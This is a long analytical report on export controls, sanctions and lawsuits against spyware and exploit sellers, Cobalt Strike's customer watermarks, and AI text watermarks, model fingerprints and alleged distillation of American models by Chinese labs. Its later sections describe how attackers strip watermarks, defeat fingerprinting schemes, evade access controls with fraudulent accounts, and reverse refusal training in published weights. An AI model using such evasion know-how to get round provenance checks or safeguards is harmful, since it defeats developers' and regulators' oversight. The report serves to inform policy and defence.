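In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Officials refuse these licences by default, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). Spyware companies need computers, cloud services and software, much of which is American. The listing did not freeze NSO's money or stop anyone from buying Pegasus.

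A March 2023 executive order forbids federal agencies to use commercial spyware that threatens American security or that foreign governments are likely to abuse. Agencies can still buy from companies they consider safe, so sellers have an incentive to choose their other customers carefully.

The blacklisting evidently hurt NSO, which spent $1.5 million on lobbying in 2022 alone, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group that has represented victims of Pegasus. Israel Hayom (2025), an Israeli newspaper, reported that the American measures had "collapsed" the country's offensive cyber industry. NSO's new chairman told the paper that they had hurt the company, though he was then trying to get it off the list and had reason to stress the damage. Israel also reacted to the listing, reportedly cutting the number of countries to which its companies could sell such tools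 from 102 to 37 that same month.

In February 2024 the State Department announced that it would deny visas to people involved in the misuse of spyware. Two months later it applied the policy to 13 people, without naming them. The policy could discourage an engineer who hopes to work in California from joining a spyware company, but nobody outside the department can tell whether it has changed anyone's choice of employer.

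The Treasury used the harsher kind of sanctions that had followed WannaCry and NotPetya against Intellexa, a group of companies behind the spyware Predator. In 2024 it sanctioned the founder Tal Dilian and several companies and associates. Recorded Future, a security company, saw Predator's network of servers shrink after the first sanctions and return within months. Google's "Sanctioned but Still Spying", published in December 2025, presented evidence that Intellexa was still using new zero-days.

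Less than four weeks later the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three of those associates but kept Dilian and the main companies on the list. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* identifies one of the three as a specialist in offshore companies. The Treasury called the removal part of its normal administrative process (Insurance Journal, *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on 'Predator' Spyware*, 2026). In February 2026 the Office of Senator Bennet (2026) released a letter to the Treasury and State secretaries about the decision that cited Google's findings.

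Countries have also tried to agree on common standards. Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024, and in April 2025 more than twenty states backed a voluntary code on exporting, buying and using commercial hacking tools. The code carries no penalties, and Israel did not sign it. Google takes part in the process, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (March 2026) still described the work as developing norms.

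### WhatsApp's lawsuit

In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install its Pegasus spyware on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp sued that October. Its owner, Meta, could afford a long case, which took more than five years to reach a jury. A judge found NSO liable in December 2024, and in May 2025 the jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. Rijo sets out this history in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (2026).

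In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensatory damages, or about $4 million, which reduced the total award from almost $120,000 per device to about $3,200. An NSO executive had testified that the company used to charge European governments about $7 million to hack 15 phones at a time, so a single contract would more than cover the reduced award.

Hamilton also issued a permanent injunction, which worried NSO more. The company had argued that such an order could put it out of business. The injunction forbids NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts or selling technology that interacts with the service, and orders it to destroy any code that depends on WhatsApp.

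WhatsApp soon had trouble enforcing the order. In June 2026 it asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging new attempts to trick users into opening malicious links. A Meta investigator told the court that he had found 23 new accounts with technical features he associated with NSO's testing. He did not explain those features in detail because NSO could have used the explanation to avoid detection. Hamilton refused the request in October, without finding that NSO had obeyed the order. She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence, as Smalley reported in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (2026).

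Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. A company that can recognise a particular spyware maker's work has to keep its method secret so that it keeps working, but a court can't simply take the company's word. Judges can review sensitive documents privately, but the accused company's lawyers will still want to see enough to challenge the evidence.

Individual victims have had less success in court than WhatsApp. Staff of El Faro, a Central American news organisation, suffered at least 226 Pegasus infections in 2020 and 2021 and sued NSO in California in 2022. The same federal district court dismissed their case for the second time on 30 September 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The plaintiffs intend to appeal.

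### New names, new countries and new owners

The Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, has done the most systematic work on how spyware companies respond to pressure. Its 2024 study traced 49 vendors and the suppliers, investors, subsidiaries and people connected with them, a total of 435 entities in 42 countries. It found that vendors repeatedly changed their names and set up in several jurisdictions at once. Candiru, for example, registered under five names between 2014 and 2020. An investigator who searches only for a company's current name may therefore miss its earlier customers and abuses.

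The Atlantic Council's 2025 update covered 561 entities in 46 countries. It also found 20 American investors it had not previously recorded, bringing the American total to 31, the most of any country. These counts come from company registers and news reports, so some of the growth may reflect better research, and they do not measure spyware sales. Still, Americans were evidently investing in the industry while US officials were trying to restrain it.

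NSO is now part of that trend. In late 2025 investors led by Robert Simonds, a Hollywood producer, bought a controlling stake. The company appointed David Friedman, a former American ambassador to Israel, as chairman, and executives hoped the sale would help get it off the blacklist, according to Kabri's *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group*. Friedman wants to sell to American police forces, Gizmodo reported, though the 2023 order restricts federal agencies' use of commercial spyware. Tech Policy Press points out that the Entity List applies only to foreign companies, so reorganising NSO as an American company could make its listing redundant. NSO was still on the list in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

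One can read this purchase as a success for the blacklist, because NSO wanted the American market badly enough to change its owners and leadership, and American courts and regulators can reach American owners more easily. But the new owners are also better placed to lobby, and so far they have only promised better behaviour. Paragon, another Israeli spyware company, also gained an American owner in 2024, when a private equity firm bought it. The following year, the American immigration service revived a $2 million contract with the company.

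### An insider with something to sell

An export licence controls only the sales a company intends to make, and Peter Williams sold his employer's exploits without its knowledge. Williams, an Australian, became general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant sells exploits to the intelligence agencies of the United States and four close allies, a shorter and more carefully chosen list of customers than most sellers have.

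Over three years, Williams stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes written contracts that included further payments for technical support. Prosecutors did not name the broker, but CyberScoop reported that details read out in court pointed to Operation Zero, which says it resells exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, 2025).

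Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* reports that Trenchant learned from the FBI in October 2024 that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker, and had Williams oversee the internal investigation. The company fired one of his subordinates as a result, and Williams let him take the blame. It adds that Williams kept selling exploits even while he was meeting FBI agents.

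In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to seven years and three months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million and a house, among other property. The court later ordered him to pay his former employer and its parent company $10 million. He had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025 and had a career to lose, so he was the kind of person the threat of prison should deter. His arrest may have deterred other insiders, but there is no way to count them.

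On the day of the sentencing, the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this was the first use of an American law against the theft of trade secrets by foreigners. The Treasury alleged that Operation Zero had resold the stolen exploits to at least one unauthorised user. Operation Zero sells mainly to Russia's government and can probably manage without American customers, but the sanctions may make it harder for the company to pay Western researchers for exploits.

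### The journey of Coruna

Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit, passed through at least three groups in 2025. It contained 23 exploits, which its developers had combined into five complete ways of taking over a phone. Google's researchers captured parts of it in February and, at the end of the year, the whole kit from fake finance websites run by criminals. In one instance the criminals had used a readable test version, which showed the researchers the developers' code names. The newest version of iOS the kit could attack was 17.2.1. Apple patched the flaw that got the attackers in with the next version, released on 22 January 2024.

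| When Google saw it | Who used it | Targets | Age of Apple's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of a surveillance company | Selected individuals | About 13 months |
| Summer 2025 | Suspected Russian spies | Visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites | About 18 months |
| End of 2025 | Criminals operating from China | Visitors to fake finance and cryptocurrency sites | About 23 months |

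Every use in the table was against phones that had not been updated for more than a year. Each update made Coruna less valuable to spies, but thieves could attack anyone who visited a website, so they still found enough old phones. The thieves replaced the spying component with one that searches for cryptocurrency wallets and the phrases that unlock them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group could not establish how the kit changed hands. It inferred "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits", which seems reasonable, though a leak or theft would also fit the evidence. It did not identify the surveillance company.

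Two former L3Harris employees, speaking anonymously, said that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna, as Franceschi-Bicchierai reported in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (2026). The security company iVerify thought the code resembled tools that others had attributed to the American government, but Kaspersky rejected that attribution, according to The Daily Perspective's *Inside the Coruna Mystery* (2026).

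It is plausible but unproven that Williams sold Coruna to Russia. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) passes on speculation that he did, and the dates would fit. But the Department of Justice has not publicly connected him with the kit, and Google's researchers did not mention him.

Another iPhone kit, DarkSword, spread even faster. Researchers disclosed it in March 2026, and within a week someone had posted a newer version on the code-sharing site GitHub. Criminals then used it to attack people through advertisements and compromised online shops (Pogorelec, *An Instagram ad was all it took*, 2026). One phone's infection began when an advertisement loaded as its owner scrolled through Instagram.

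Three quarters of iPhone infections are now criminal, according to Antipov's (2026) article on iVerify's findings, *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов*. Pogorelec reports that nearly one in 900 of iVerify's consumer iPhone scans showed signs of spyware. The rate for all iPhones could be quite different, because people who scan their phones probably worry about spyware more than most.

*MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) traced a single advertising operation that used exploits from the Coruna and DarkSword families. It linked the operation to more than 480 domains between May and November 2026 and found targets in over 47 countries. The operators had not written the exploits. In December, WhatsApp said it would require users of vulnerable iPhones to update their software (*WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks*, The Hacker News, 2026). Export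 officials and courts have no comparable way to reach the people now using these exploits.

### Deterring companies or moving the trade

Supporters of sanctions and lawsuits argue that a spyware company is much easier to deter than a gang or an intelligence service because it needs banks, investors and skilled staff who like to travel. NSO's lobbying and change of owners suggest that the pressure hurt it. The German company FinFisher is a stronger example. Prosecutors in Munich raided it in 2020 over suspected unlicensed exports and later targeted its bank accounts, and by early 2022 it was insolvent. In 2023 the prosecutors charged four former managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence.

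Opponents reply that governments will keep wanting to read people's messages, and that if careful countries restrict their companies, customers will buy from less careful ones. Some Israeli specialists have already moved to Spain, where several new companies have opened in Barcelona. Operation Zero advertises openly from a country whose government has no wish to stop it.

The effect of controls on total harm depends on how many customers find another supplier and how much worse the new suppliers are. In an invented example, 100 governments each use spyware to do the same amount of harm, and controls close the companies that supply 40 of them. If 30 of the 40 find another supplier and behave as before, total harm falls by 10 per cent. If their new suppliers let them do more, total harm rises once each of the 30 does over a third more harm than before (60 + 30 × 1.33 ≈ 100). If only 10 find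 another supplier, each would have to do more than four times as much harm as before for the total to rise.

Nobody has measured either quantity. The opponents' argument also assumes that existing suppliers restrain their customers, but the records of Hacking Team and NSO give little reason to believe they did so reliably. A government that has lost Pegasus may struggle to find anything as good, since few companies can maintain a supply of iPhone exploits. A government with money can overcome that difficulty over time, and Williams showed how a broker can obtain such exploits without developing them.

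Deterrence is most likely to work on companies that want American customers or investors, as NSO does. It also depends on governments keeping up the pressure. The three people connected with Intellexa came off the sanctions list after 15 to 21 months, while Google was still finding new attacks that used Intellexa's exploits. Removing them that soon may weaken the deterrent for people considering jobs at spyware companies.

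## Watermarks that trace copies: Cobalt Strike and AI models

If each customer's copy of the Coruna iPhone exploits had carried a different hidden mark, Google's researchers might have been able to tell whose copy had reached spies and thieves. The makers of Cobalt Strike, a commercial hacking tool that criminals have pirated for years, put such a mark in their product. AI developers now hope that marks will help them recognise text their models wrote, stolen copies of their models, and rival models trained on their models' answers.

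### A customer number in every copy

The American programmer Raphael Mudge released Cobalt Strike in 2012 for *red teams*, specialists an organisation hires to attack its network and see whether anyone notices. The tester runs a small program called Beacon on a computer inside the network. Beacon contacts the tester's server for instructions, which lets the tester copy files, collect passwords and move on to other machines. Ransomware gangs need to do the same things, and Proofpoint reported that hackers' use of Cobalt Strike rose by 161 per cent between 2019 and 2020.

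Fortra, the American company that now owns Cobalt Strike, vets buyers before selling them a licence, which costs thousands of dollars per user per year. It can turn away a buyer who has no plausible business or is from a country under sanctions. But vetting cannot stop the software from spreading once an approved customer loses control of the file or a pirate disables the licence check. Pirated copies have long circulated on criminal forums.

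Cobalt Strike also writes a customer number from the licence into every Beacon it produces. Investigators call this number a watermark. It is 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion values. Someone who recovers a Beacon from a hacked computer can read the number, and Fortra can look up the customer it belongs to.

The number identifies a copy of the software but is little help in identifying who was using it. One of the most common numbers in criminal attacks is 305,419,896, which is 12345678 in the base-16 notation programmers use. Evidently a pirate, rather than the vendor, put it into a copy that several gangs went on to use. A zero usually means a trial or pirated copy.

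A real customer's number is more useful, but at best it gives Fortra someone to ask. The customer may have been carrying out an authorised test, an employee may have misused the tool, or a thief may have taken the customer's copy. Someone may even have forged the number to mislead investigators.

The value of a match between two attacks depends on how rare the number is. In an invented example, an investigator initially puts the chance that one gang carried out both at 1 in 11. If a quarter of unrelated attacks carry the same number, finding it in both raises that chance only to 29 per cent. If just one unrelated attack in 10,000 carries it, the chance rises to 99.9 per cent. Both results assume that the gang always uses the same copy and that nobody else has imitated its number. Even if those assumptions hold, the investigator still wouldn't know who the gang is.

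Defenders also used a simpler mark, the software's version. In November 2022 Google published rules for detecting 34 versions of Cobalt Strike. Pirated copies were usually at least one version behind, so defenders could block old versions without affecting customers who kept theirs up to date.

### Taking down the servers

Every Beacon needs a server to report to, and a hosting company can switch that server off. In March 2023 a federal court in New York authorised Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share warnings about attacks, to disrupt servers running pirated copies. Their case rested partly on copyright in the software. Microsoft said that ransomware associated with the pirated copies had been used in more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

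Police followed with Operation Morpheus, led by Britain's National Crime Agency and coordinated by Europol, the European Union's police agency. In one week of June 2024 they flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries. The providers took down 593 of them, or 86 per cent.

In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies it saw in use had fallen by 80 per cent over two years. It also said that the partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains, and that the average time from detecting a server to taking it down had dropped to under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

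Fortra did not publish the counts behind the 80 per cent figure or explain exactly what it had counted. Researchers usually look for Cobalt Strike by scanning the internet for servers that respond in a characteristic way, so operators who disguise their servers drop out of the count while still using the tool.

Faster takedowns could also lower the count without reducing the number of servers that criminals set up. The number running at any moment is roughly the number set up each week multiplied by the weeks each one lasts. In a hypothetical case where criminals set up 100 servers a week, cutting each server's life from five weeks to one would reduce the number a scan finds from 500 to 100, also an 80 per cent fall. Criminals would start as many attacks as before, though they would still be worse off, because they may lose the victim if a server disappears in the middle of an attack.

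Some hackers had begun to move to other tools before the court order. Microsoft reported in August 2022 that both spies and ransomware gangs were adopting Sliver, an open-source program similar to Cobalt Strike. The maker of Brute Ratel, another competitor, also vetted buyers, but a pirated copy was circulating by September 2022. In 2025 researchers found ransomware gangs using a newer open-source tool, AdaptixC2. The early dates suggest that gangs moved partly because security software had become better at recognising Cobalt Strike, so the lawsuit does not fully explain either the decline or the shift to other tools.

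An open-source tool has no buyers to vet and no customer numbers to trace, so some of the activity has probably moved to software that gives investigators fewer clues. Many criminals kept using Cobalt Strike, however, and Recorded Future's survey of malicious servers in 2024 ranked it first among tools of its kind. Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks the campaign prevented.

### Three kinds of mark in AI

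People use the word "watermark" for several different things in AI, and the confusion matters in the dispute between American and Chinese companies.

| Name | Where the mark is | What finding it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Output watermark | In text, images or sound that a model produced | A particular model or company's system generated this item |
| Model fingerprint | In a model's weights, or in its answers to particular questions | This model is a copy or a modified version of another |
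| Training trace | In the behaviour of a model that learned from another's outputs | This model's training data included the other model's outputs |

Cobalt Strike's customer number is most similar to a model fingerprint, because it identifies a copy of the tool rather than its output. Most research and nearly all legislation have been about output watermarks.

### Testing a text for a watermark

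A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Often several candidates would do equally well. A text watermark influences the choice among them to leave a pattern that readers don't notice.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before each word, the system uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary at random into a marked set and an unmarked set, then makes the marked words slightly more likely. The division changes from word to word, so no word becomes suspiciously common. Without the model, anyone with the key can reconstruct the divisions and count how many words fell in the marked set.

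If half the vocabulary is in the marked set each time, a person who doesn't know the key will hit it about half the time. For a text of *T* words with *m* in the marked set, the test is:

*z = (m − 0.5T) ÷ √(0.25T)*

The top of the fraction is the number of marked words beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom is the typical size of chance variation. In a 200-word text, chance gives about 100 marked words, with a typical variation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, then *z* = 30 ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. About one in 75,000 unmarked texts would score this high.

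| Words checked | Words in the marked set | *z* | Chance in an unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 2.3 | 1 in 60 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 570 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

The proportion of marked words is nearly the same in every row, but the longer texts give much stronger evidence, so a watermark is of little use for a short message. False positives also add up when someone checks many texts. A company that ran the 200-word test on 10 million texts written by people would wrongly flag about 130.

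Mixing marked text with unmarked text weakens the signal. If a student puts those 200 marked words in an essay with 200 of their own, the expected count is 230 out of 400, and *z* falls to 3. The calculation also treats each word as a separate trial, so a text that repeats a phrase can look more marked than it is, unless the detector ignores the repetitions. A model asked to recite a poem or list the prime numbers has almost no choice of words, which leaves hardly any room for a mark.

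Watermarking works on a large scale when the developer runs the model and nobody tries to defeat the watermark. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of Google's SynthID method on nearly 20 million responses from the company's Gemini chatbot. Users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally.

Developers may still hesitate to use watermarks. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI had a working text watermark it had not released. In a company survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a rival did not.

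### How strong a watermark can be

The developer of a closed model adds the watermark on its own machines, but someone who downloads the weights of an open model runs the software that chooses the words and can leave the watermark out. Developers have therefore tried training the model itself to produce marked text. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) evaluated such methods in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source Language Models* and found that the marks did not survive ordinary changes such as further training, which people make for innocent reasons.

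Watermarking has a theoretical limit even for closed models. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an adversary can remove any watermark without noticeably lowering the quality of the output, even without knowing the secret key or how the watermark works.

A watermark detector with few false positives must treat most good answers to a question as unmarked. If an adversary can turn a marked answer into a roughly random good one, the new answer will almost certainly be unmarked.

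The proof needs two main assumptions. The first is that the adversary can tell whether a changed answer is still as good as the original. The second is that the adversary can change an answer without making it worse, often enough that repeated changes could eventually produce nearly any other good answer. Both seem reasonable for an ordinary essay, since judging an essay is usually easier than writing one, and both become more reasonable as freely available models improve.

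Defenders of watermarking can reply that the second assumption fails when a question has very few good answers, but those cases also leave little room for a watermark. A better reply is that the theorem sets no useful limit on the resources an adversary would need, and someone who could produce equally good work with few resources would not have needed the marked model.

Watermarks can also meet the weaker standard of surviving random errors. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) constructs a watermark that provably survives a fixed proportion of such errors, under standard cryptographic assumptions. An adversary's changes aren't random, but much of the ordinary damage to a text is closer to random.

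Experiments since then have mostly favoured attackers. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) tested an attack on image watermarks, after which detectors found even the most resistant scheme's mark only 43 per cent of the time. Watermarks seem useful for labelling the work of people who have no reason to hide its origin. That covers most AI content, but it excludes most of the people this kind of control is supposed to catch.

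### Laws that require marks

The European Union and China both require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. It exempts tools that only help with standard editing. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that May to give systems already on the market until 2 December. Providers that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

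The first draft of a voluntary code on how to comply, published in December 2025, acknowledged that no single technique was good enough. It proposed combining *metadata*, information stored with a file, with marks in the content itself. It also called for developers of open-weight models to build marks into the weights, the approach that Gloaguen and colleagues had found inadequate.

China's rules on labelling synthetic content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible labels on content that might mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's metadata that identify the company that generated it. Online platforms must check the metadata and warn users about content that appears synthetic. Users can ask for a version without the visible label if they take responsibility for labelling it, and the company must then keep a record for at least six months. The rules forbid maliciously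 deleting, forging or hiding a label.

Both laws are meant to help the public recognise synthetic content. They may help against fraud and fake news, but neither helps a developer trace a leaked copy of its weights. Metadata labels are also easily lost, since many programs discard them when converting a file. As with export licences, most of the burden of complying will fall on honest companies.

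### Recognising a stolen model

A developer that suspects someone of copying its weights can look in the suspected copy for a fingerprint, which may be there by accident. In June 2024 a Chinese team showed that Llama3-V, a model by three American students, could read ancient characters written on bamboo strips. The Chinese team had taught its own model this skill using private data, and Llama3-V made similar mistakes. Two of the students apologised and took their model down.

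Few cases are that clear. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared statistical patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model with those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and reported a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied that it had built Pangu by training Qwen further. The correlation is weak evidence of copying without a comparison to models of unrelated origin, which may also correlate strongly because developers use similar designs and data.

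Developers can also plant fingerprints by training a model to give a particular answer to a secret question. If a suspect model gives the same unusual answers to several such questions, the match is probably not a coincidence. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues reported in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) that they put 24,576 fingerprints into one model without harming its performance. With that many fingerprints, a developer could put a different combination in each customer's copy and find out whose leaked, much as Fortra can with its customer numbers.

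Later in 2025, some of the same researchers tested ten recent fingerprinting schemes against an attacker trying to avoid identification. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* reports that all ten failed and that the models remained useful after the attacks. Planted fingerprints can still catch a careless thief, or a company that breaks its licence without expecting anyone to check. But the developer must be able to query the suspect model, which an intelligence service would be unlikely to allow.

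### What one model leaves in another

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another so that the first acquires some of the second's abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a closed model, without access to its weights, by asking it many questions and training on the answers.

A watermark can survive this process. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues trained models on text from a watermarked model, then tested whether the new models favoured the marked words. When they had access to the new model's weights, they detected the training with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of error, even if only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. But in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025),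 Pan, Liu and colleagues found that a company could keep the watermark out of its model and still retain the knowledge it had gained.

Without a watermark, the evidence of copying is much weaker. Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI text, reported in 2025 that its system classified 74 per cent of texts by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as OpenAI's work. DeepSeek's earlier V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Distillation would explain both facts, but so might ordinary training on web pages, which have included a lot of ChatGPT's writing since 2023.

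### The dispute over Chinese models

On 21 July 2026 the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that "watermarks of our US large language models" had turned up on many Chinese models (The Standard, *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*). The next day Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Fable 5, the most powerful model the American company Anthropic had released to the public (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which beat American models on some tests.

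No public document sets out which watermarks Bessent meant, how anyone tested for them or how often the test gives false alarms. He may have meant a statistical test like the one Sander and colleagues developed, or only that Chinese models sometimes sound like American ones, which would be a very different kind of evidence.

Anthropic relied on evidence other than watermarks when it accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with the models. It attributed 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its evidence was IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the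 public profiles of senior staff.

Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. This is hard to explain as ordinary use, although outsiders can't check Anthropic's description against the records.

Just Security also quotes an OpenAI disclosure stating that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had found ways around the company's access restrictions. Toner (2026), a researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract abilities from American models. The most open evidence comes from Chinese sources. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026),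 Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA officially accused the three companies that Anthropic had named, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a common, neutral technique. The American agencies accept that distillation itself is legitimate, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), but object to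 the use of fraudulent accounts and the evasion of developers' controls.

The specific claim about Kimi K3 is weaker than the general one. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, as saying that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. He joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. But Anthropic had announced Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before K3 came out. That is very little time to train a large model from scratch, though it might be enough to add a final round of training on another model's answers. Xian's argument also doesn't apply to the earlier Claude models that Anthropic accused Moonshot of exploiting.

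Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had another reason to doubt that distillation explained K3's quality. He argued that if it did, anyone could catch up by training on K3's own output, and nobody has (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He thinks distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the best American ones and companies rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. His argument works well against the idea that Chinese companies merely copy, but less well against the claim that copying saves them time and money. Anthropic also says that some of the companies used Claude for reinforcement learning, to grade answers or create tasks.

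Not all American companies endorsed the government's accusation either. The day after Bessent's interview, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from his company's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI did accuse people working for Moonshot of being responsible for the core of a campaign it had stopped on 28 July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for naming Moonshot.

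### What a real watermark would prove

If the Treasury published a sound test showing an American company's watermark in a Chinese model, it would support only part of the accusation.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The Chinese model learned from an American model's text | A watermark test, with its error rate and results for unrelated models |
| The Chinese company collected the text in breach of the rules | Account, payment and network records |
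| The text explains the Chinese model's abilities | A comparison of similar models trained with and without it |

A company could have bought marked text from a data supplier or gathered it from the web without knowing where it came from. A strong signal would make accidental collection a less likely explanation, since stray web pages would be a small fraction of the training data. False matches also become more likely as more models are tested. If officials tested 20 unrelated models, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false match, the chance of at least one would be about 18 per cent.

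Even a proven case of distillation might not legally be theft. Several experts quoted by Shen said that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Collecting that output through false accounts breaks the developer's terms of use, but a contract is hard to enforce against a company in China. Sanctions or the Entity List, both of which Bessent threatened in July, are therefore more useful to the American government. Officials can use either without proof that would satisfy a court, so outsiders have good reason to want the evidence published.

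Anthropic says that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals, so distillation could spread dangerous abilities without protections. It is unclear how far this has happened. Axios reported that a joint British and American evaluation in July found Kimi K3 well behind other leading models at hacking. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos model at hacking. Neither the evaluation nor the warning shows how much of the models' ability came from distillation.

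### Blocking distillation at the source

A trace in a finished model comes too late to stop the distillation, so developers have concentrated on detecting it as it happens. This is difficult because each account can look harmless. According to Johnson, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July, an average of four each. The resellers that Anthropic described mix distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic and replace any account the company closes.

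Developers therefore compare accounts, looking for shared payment methods, matching schedules and thousands of variations on the same question. They also warn one another, since a campaign that loses access to one company's model may continue on another's. The American agencies recommended changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. These measures also burden honest users. eSecurity Planet points out that a business sending many similar requests can resemble a distiller, and Anthropic has tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters most often posed as them.

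There is some evidence that the blocking works. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). This claim rests on a single anonymous source, and a company that misses a release date has reasons to blame others. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on one of its existing models and says it performs as well as models three or four times the size.

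## Open-weight AI models: what can be controlled before and after the weights are published

Moonshot and Z.AI, two of the Chinese companies that American agencies accuse of distillation, publish the weights of their leading models. Before publication, a developer can choose what a model learns, test how dangerous it could become and decide to withhold the weights. Afterwards, the developer can do little except rely on the law and any help other companies give.

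### What publication changes

The developer of a closed model can screen customers and requests, fix safeguards that people have learned to bypass, and withdraw the model. None of these measures works on a copy that runs elsewhere. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This training still applies when the model is copied, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

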